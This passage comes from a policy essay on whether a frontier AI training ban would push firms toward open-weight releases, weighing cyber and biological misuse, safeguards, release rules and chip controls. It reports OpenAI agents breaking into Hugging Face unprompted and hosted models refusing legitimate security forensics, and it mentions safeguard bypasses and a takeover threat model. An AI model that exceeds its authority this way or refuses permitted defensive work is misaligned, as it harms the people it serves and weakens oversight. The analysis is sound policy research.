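For premise 5, the useful comparison is between the best open model some years into a ban and the best one there would have been without it. Without a ban, open developers benefit from better methods, larger training runs and spillover from the frontier. The Scher agreement would cap the runs, reduce the spillover and restrict research on methods, and it would apply to Chinese labs too. If governments enforced it, the best open model would almost certainly be weaker than it would otherwise have been, even if every barred firm published everything it trained, so premise 5 would probably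 be false.

The Intelsat draft is less reassuring. Its limit of 10^27 FLOP is far above what open developers were using in 2025, so it would barely slow them at first, and barred firms could add their staff and chips to open development. The best open model could easily be stronger than it would have been without the ban, at least until outside developers reached the limit or lost much of the spillover.

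### Attacks with open models

In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case in which a Chinese-speaking individual connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program and directed it through the messaging app Telegram (Poireault, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*). When the first attack failed, the agent searched for known flaws by itself and chose new targets. The three autonomous break-in attempts that Poireault lists all failed. The attacker manually stole data from one system and ran commands on another, but the campaign didn't fully compromise any of its intended targets.

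Unit 42 still considers the case a warning, because the attacker kept improving the system and needed little skill to set it up. The case is weaker evidence about open weights in particular, because DeepSeek also sells hosted access to its models and the attacker briefly tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools.

Experienced groups may be getting more out of these models. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malicious software. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the groups used, though DeepSeek's are popular with hackers in China. The groups might have increased their attacks anyway, and state agencies are among the users most likely to find a substitute if a particular model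 isn't available.

Newer open models can do more without help. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

These cases are consistent with an increase in attacks, mostly of familiar kinds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) said that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

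### Biological risk

Biology matters more to the comparison because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people, and because governments are less able to prevent an attack by controlling materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which need scarce fissile material, with biological threats, which start from materials that are abundant in nature.

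Two studies from February 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI helps beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no biology experience on difficult computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants.

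In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, the participants attempted tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

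The AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one, but probably not with the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found in on-screen tasks. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

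Both studies used closed models from 2025. Open models have since caught up with these, so the results are a reasonable guide to what people could do with the open models of early 2026, but not with those of December. Both studies also tested novices, so the results reveal little about trained biologists. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can increasingly run specialised biological design tools by themselves, which lets more people use those tools and lets experts test many more designs. A trained biologist with such an agent might pose a greater risk than the novices in either trial.

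### How long safeguards last

Built-in safeguards in an open model mainly affect opportunists. They still have some value in Commey's model because they deter people who won't make the effort to remove them. In the baseline, the safeguards stop 62% of opportunistic misuse but make defenders 13% less effective.

Some developers barely include safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude, though Claude is their own company's product.

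Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but the results so far are discouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines Evo 2, a biology model trained this way, and finds that it may still have learned some of what its developers tried to exclude.

People can also get around the safeguards on hosted models. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards on models from xAI and Google. A displaced release therefore adds less risk than it would if hosted models were perfectly guarded, but the added risk lasts longer because developers can't patch downloaded copies.

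### Defenders' use of open models

The best example of defensive use comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The company's security team wanted AI to help reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. According to Commey, hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records in-house. Shen (2026) also reported the episode in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*.

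Nobody measured how much longer the work would have taken without GLM-5.2. Defenders also don't always need open weights. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders using Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A joint project could run a similar program, ideally with a way for verified security teams to get past the model's refusals in an emergency.

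Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone installs the fix. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Early access gives defenders some time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Commey gives a formula for the chance that such partners finish protecting themselves before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

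chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' rate of deployment, λ is the sophisticated adversaries' rate of substitution, and τ is the head start in years. With the baseline values μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a two-month head start works about 32% of the time and a one-year head start about 70%. Barred firms competing for users would have little commercial reason to wait a year.

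Some benefits of openness are unrelated to security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions privacy, independent research and access for poorer regions, and suggests that these may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Under a strict training limit, barred firms would probably release mostly models this weak at first.

### Weighing misuse against frontier failures

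Most misuse so far has done limited damage. A hacked company loses data or money but can usually recover. Nobody could recover from an AI system that took control permanently, so a ban on frontier training that increased misuse could still be worthwhile if it made that outcome even slightly less likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that such a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive. If we count only expected deaths, the break-even change in the yearly chance of takeover is slight. It equals the extra deaths from misuse each year divided by eight billion.

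| Assumed effect of displaced releases | Expected extra deaths a year | Yearly cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| More cybercrime, some of it against hospitals | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| The same, plus a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million | 11,000 | about 1 in 730,000 |
| The same cybercrime, plus a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 million | 1,001,000 | about 1 in 8,000 |

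If somebody thinks frontier AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, and that a ban would halve that chance, the reduction is 1 in 200, which is enough to justify the ban in every row. Giving weight to future generations would strengthen the case. Somebody who thinks the ban would reduce the risk by one in a million would support it in the first row and oppose it in the other two.

Nobody can measure an extinction risk to one part in a million, so the first two rows depend mostly on whether a person takes the frontier danger seriously at all. The frontier failures of 2026 don't settle this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, but the damage was limited, much like the damage from an ordinary hack. Supporters of a ban see such incidents as early signs of something worse, while sceptics can point out that people contained them.

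The possibility of mass-casualty attacks changes the comparison far more than any plausible rise in cybercrime. It raises the break-even point a thousandfold from the first row to the last, and it makes the misuse side irreversible too, since nobody can undo a pandemic or recall the weights that helped start it. The laboratory trial gives some reassurance about novices using 2025 models, but no comparable trial has tested trained biologists using the agents of late 2026. If an open model gave those biologists the help they lacked, a later trial could confirm it only after people had downloaded the weights.

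## Measures that could reduce displacement

Supporters of a training ban can reply that barred firms would turn to open-weight releases only if the ban were badly drafted and left publication unrestricted, so governments should restrict publication too. The 1930 limits on cruisers give this reply some support, because the navies that accepted them gave up some of the ships they had planned.

A rule against publishing dangerous models would make premise 3 false for the models that matter if every firm obeyed it. But governments would then have to enforce a second restriction with its own costs and legal problems, and it is fair to count these when judging the training ban. Other measures could make up for a release rule that fails to stop some releases by targeting different premises.

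### Approval before publication

A release rule would require a developer to submit a capable model to a regulator before publishing the weights, and the regulator could block publication. If that happened, the developer could still sell hosted access to the model. Barred firms would probably respond by keeping their better models closed and publishing weaker ones.

The rule would have to cover models that already exist. A training limit applies only to new training, so a company could lawfully publish a frontier model it had finished the week before the limit took effect. Under a strict limit, that model might remain stronger for years than anything barred firms could train. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on such a model, but removing its safeguards would take far less compute.

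Testing would also have to be very reliable. Suppose barred firms submit 20 dangerous models over several years, and testers have a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Weights can also leak. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

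In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its "diffusion rule", which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one.

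Controlling something that foreigners can already download achieves little, which was a reason for both exemptions. However, they also gave companies an incentive to publish their weights. A company that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could release them publicly instead, which would also free competitors' smaller closed models from the rule. An essay in Just Security links the exemption for open models partly to the backlash against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

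The Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule never had much effect. Two days before the compliance deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security told officials not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

A voluntary framework from August 2026 had a similar gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework provided for a 30-day government review of advanced closed models before release but excluded open ones. A developer could therefore have avoided the review by publishing its model's weights, although firms have little reason to do that when the review is voluntary. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) described reported plans to include powerful open models too.

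### The precedent of encryption

The United States has tried before to license software that people wanted to publish. For much of the 1990s, it classed strong encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a licence, and posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it.

In the early 1990s, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999, a divided appeals court agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The court objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding, and that applicants had no prompt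 access to a court.

The appeals court then withdrew this decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein's victory therefore left no binding appeals ruling, even about source code.

Weights may have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. In the 1999 Bernstein decision, the court stressed that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and it did not extend its ruling to all software. People don't read model weights to exchange ideas, although researchers do study and modify them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Going by Bernstein, these would include clear criteria, short deadlines and quick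 appeals. They would also make it harder for a regulator to block a model on a vague suspicion.

The encryption controls restrained large companies but almost no one else. Netscape, then a leading browser company, obeyed the rules and gave foreign users a version with weaker, 40-bit keys. A French researcher broke one of those keys in eight days in 1995. But PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The rules didn't cover printed books, so supporters later printed PGP's source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

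This is fairly encouraging for a release rule, because barred firms would resemble Netscape much more than Zimmermann. Outsiders would also have more trouble replacing a large model than an encryption program, which a good programmer could write from published mathematics. The printing loophole would be useless because Meta's 816-billion-weight model would fill about 270 million pages, at one character per weight and 3,000 characters per page.

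The same model would fit on an ordinary hard drive, though, and one copy abroad would be enough to defeat a release rule. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, notes that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. A release rule could stop most deliberate publication by barred firms, but it couldn't guarantee that no strong model would get out.

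### Hiring the staff and leasing the chips

Governments could instead remove the resources that barred firms would put into open models, which would target premises 1 and 2. The joint project could do this by hiring researchers, leasing data centres, awarding development contracts and selling shares, much as the Intelsat plan proposes.

Staff would cost the project far less than data centres, which it would need anyway if it planned very large training runs. Paying 20,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $20 billion a year, or about 6% of what the four largest American spenders put into AI infrastructure in 2025. Both the headcount and the salary are invented, but the headcount is within the range that Scher and colleagues give for people able to contribute to superintelligence research.

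Contracts could also support a release rule. A firm might promise not to publish capable weights in exchange for development work or shares, and this promise should be easier to defend in court than a licensing system. Binding individual employees would be harder. The MAGIC proposal relies on non-compete clauses, which are generally unenforceable in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

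The main weakness is that hiring most researchers may not be enough. If the project recruited 95% of those 20,000, the remaining 1,000 could probably still staff several labs. People who distrust the project or believe strongly in open models would be the least likely to join, so they would be overrepresented among those 1,000. Grants kept many Soviet scientists in research, but mostly where they had few other options, whereas these researchers could get jobs at Nvidia or Meta. Hiring nearly everyone who understands frontier AI would also leave few experts to criticise the project from outside.

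### Cheap access to the project's models

The project could reduce demand for open models by selling hosted access to better ones. Application companies would have less reason to build on a barred firm's model, so fewer investors would fund such models, and premises 2 and 3 would be weaker. People who want to avoid monitoring would still prefer open weights. The measure would therefore reduce misuse only by drawing away the ordinary customers whose money or attention makes open development worthwhile.

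The project would have to charge low prices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) attributes the success of Chinese open models largely to price, since competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Matching those prices while also paying for frontier training would probably require a subsidy.

Customers would also have to trust that access would continue. According to an article in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The next day, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company in any country could run on its own hardware.

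Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order didn't prompt its development, but it did give Zhipu an excellent sales pitch. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). A joint project would face the same suspicion that it might cut customers off, particularly from those outside its member countries. It could offer long contracts and require several governments to agree before it cut off a lawful customer, but those promises would slow its response to misuse.

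Distillation is the other problem, because hosted access might reduce displacement and increase spillover at the same time. In the earlier formula, set the barred effort E at 100 and the added harm per displaced unit m at 2. Suppose that hosted access cuts the displacement rate d from 0.12 to 0.08. The result then depends on S, the harm that the ban avoids by reducing spillover:

| Case | d | S | Change in misuse harm |
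|---|---|---|---|
| No hosted access | 0.12 | 20 | +4 |
| Hosted access, some distillation | 0.08 | 16 | 0 |
| Hosted access, heavy distillation | 0.08 | 8 | +8 |

Hosted access removes 8 points of displacement harm in this example, so it reduces misuse overall only if distillation lowers S by less than 8 points. Nobody has good estimates of either quantity. The project could limit distillation by checking customers' identities and watching for bulk collection of answers, though strict checks would drive some customers back to open models.

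### Restricting research

A fixed limit on training compute would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that makes general models more capable. Developers training models above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would use interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence to look for secret research. These measures would weaken premise 4 by limiting the capability of the models that barred firms could lawfully train.

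Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a slower rate than the sixfold yearly gain discussed earlier. Even at that rate, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

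Slowing research could therefore have a large effect. At the sixfold annual rate, four years of unrestricted progress would multiply the effective limit by 6^4, or about 1,300. If the restrictions cut the pace to a quarter of that, the limit would rise only sixfold over the same four years. A barred firm limited to 10^24 FLOP could then train models only slightly better than those of 2025.

It is uncertain whether governments could slow research that much. The approved list wouldn't apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, where researchers could try out many ideas, so inspectors would have to rely on what people tell them. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people have the necessary skills. But AI systems have since taken over part of this research, and a small team with a strong model might now do work that once took a large team. A method published in a country outside the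 agreement would also be available to everyone.

Research restrictions would do a lot of harm even if they worked. The methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train also make useful models cheaper, and many university researchers would have to abandon lawful work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defend it only as necessary to prevent superintelligence. Reducing displacement would be a weak reason on its own for such drastic restrictions, since a release rule would interfere with far fewer people.

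### Chips and hosting services

Governments can't recall published weights, but people still need hardware to use them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks if they target the right chokepoints. Candidates include chips and the large hosting services that rent out computing power and run open models for customers. A government could require these services to check who their customers are, watch for misuse and refuse to run models that had failed a safety test.

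How well this worked would depend on the size of the model. The Scher agreement would allow unmonitored groups of chips with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, equal to 16 H100s. If each weight takes up 4 bits, the weights alone need this much memory:

| Model | Weights | Memory | 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 6 |
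| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Kimi K3 would be slightly too large for an unmonitored group of chips, unless someone compressed it further or ran it much more slowly. The other two would fit easily. Under a strict training limit, barred firms would mostly publish smaller models, so controls on hosting would miss many of the releases the ban had prompted.

American officials have already moved towards making hosts responsible. In the diffusion rule, they warned cloud companies that they could be liable if a foreign customer trained a controlled model on their machines and exported it without a licence. In the summer of 2026, according to another Lawfare article, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would hold American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would keep some lawful businesses from using the models, but a criminal could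 still run them by renting chips abroad or buying a few.

Chip controls would be harder to avoid. According to testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, American output for the year is equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, at least 43 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. Members of an agreement could therefore restrict how many models outsiders train, which would weaken premise 1. But chip shortages may have encouraged Chinese labs to publish their weights, so the controls could raise the displacement rate while reducing the total effort available.

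### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Any of these measures would meet organised opposition. On 24 July, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a group of technology companies signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions can't easily be traced, but it opposes prohibiting open weights. It warns that early restrictions could weaken competition and drive innovation overseas. It also defends distillation as a common technique and calls for narrower rules to deal with unlawful copying.

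According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, a company's income helps predict its position. Yet Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, signed within days, while Anthropic did not.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones causing harm. He instead supported tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

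The two sides disagree more about who should bear the burden of proof than about prohibition. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release and doubts that openness always favours defenders. In biology, for example, someone might use a model to make a virus quickly, but producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. Mandatory tests would reduce displacement only if a regulator could block a model that failed. Protections introduced only after demonstrated harm would come too late to prevent the first dangerous release.

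The Manhattan Institute's proposal would require labs that use an antitrust safe harbour to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Leading labs have asked Congress for the safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation without being sued as a cartel. Applying the publication requirement to barred firms would increase the number of releases, so it wouldn't reduce displacement. But it could make the releases safer, and a steady supply of approved models might reduce demand for unapproved ones.

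### Concentrated power and countries outside

The letter's signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a related criticism from David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, and others that stricter scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) gives some support to this criticism by pointing out that the White House kept its August framework secret and that open-source developers were largely absent when officials previewed it to the industry.

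Scher and colleagues answer a broader version of this objection. They accept that governments could abuse powers to monitor chips and track researchers, but think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument is stronger for their own proposed agreement, which would stop everyone from building superintelligence, than for a joint project that might build it. If such a project also hired most researchers and its member governments decided which models others could publish, those governments would control both the strongest AI and the main alternative to it. Public criteria, independent appeals and scheduled releases of the project's older, safer models would reduce that danger but not remove it.

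None of these measures directly binds a country outside the agreement. Amodei says safety testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China would benefit too. China's draft export controls would allow most open releases. Members could use sanctions and chip controls to pressure countries that refused to join. A second essay in Just Security predicts that such controls will gain time at best, because open releases now spread AI development around the world.

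A release rule limited to member countries would be most useful while their firms were ahead. If Chinese labs had already published models as strong as those of a barred American firm, blocking the American release would prevent little misuse and would push lawful customers towards the Chinese models. If the American model were a year ahead, blocking it could keep that capability from attackers for most of the year. Many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China, so an agreement without China could stop members' firms from shifting to open-weight releases and still leave the public exposed to nearly equivalent models.
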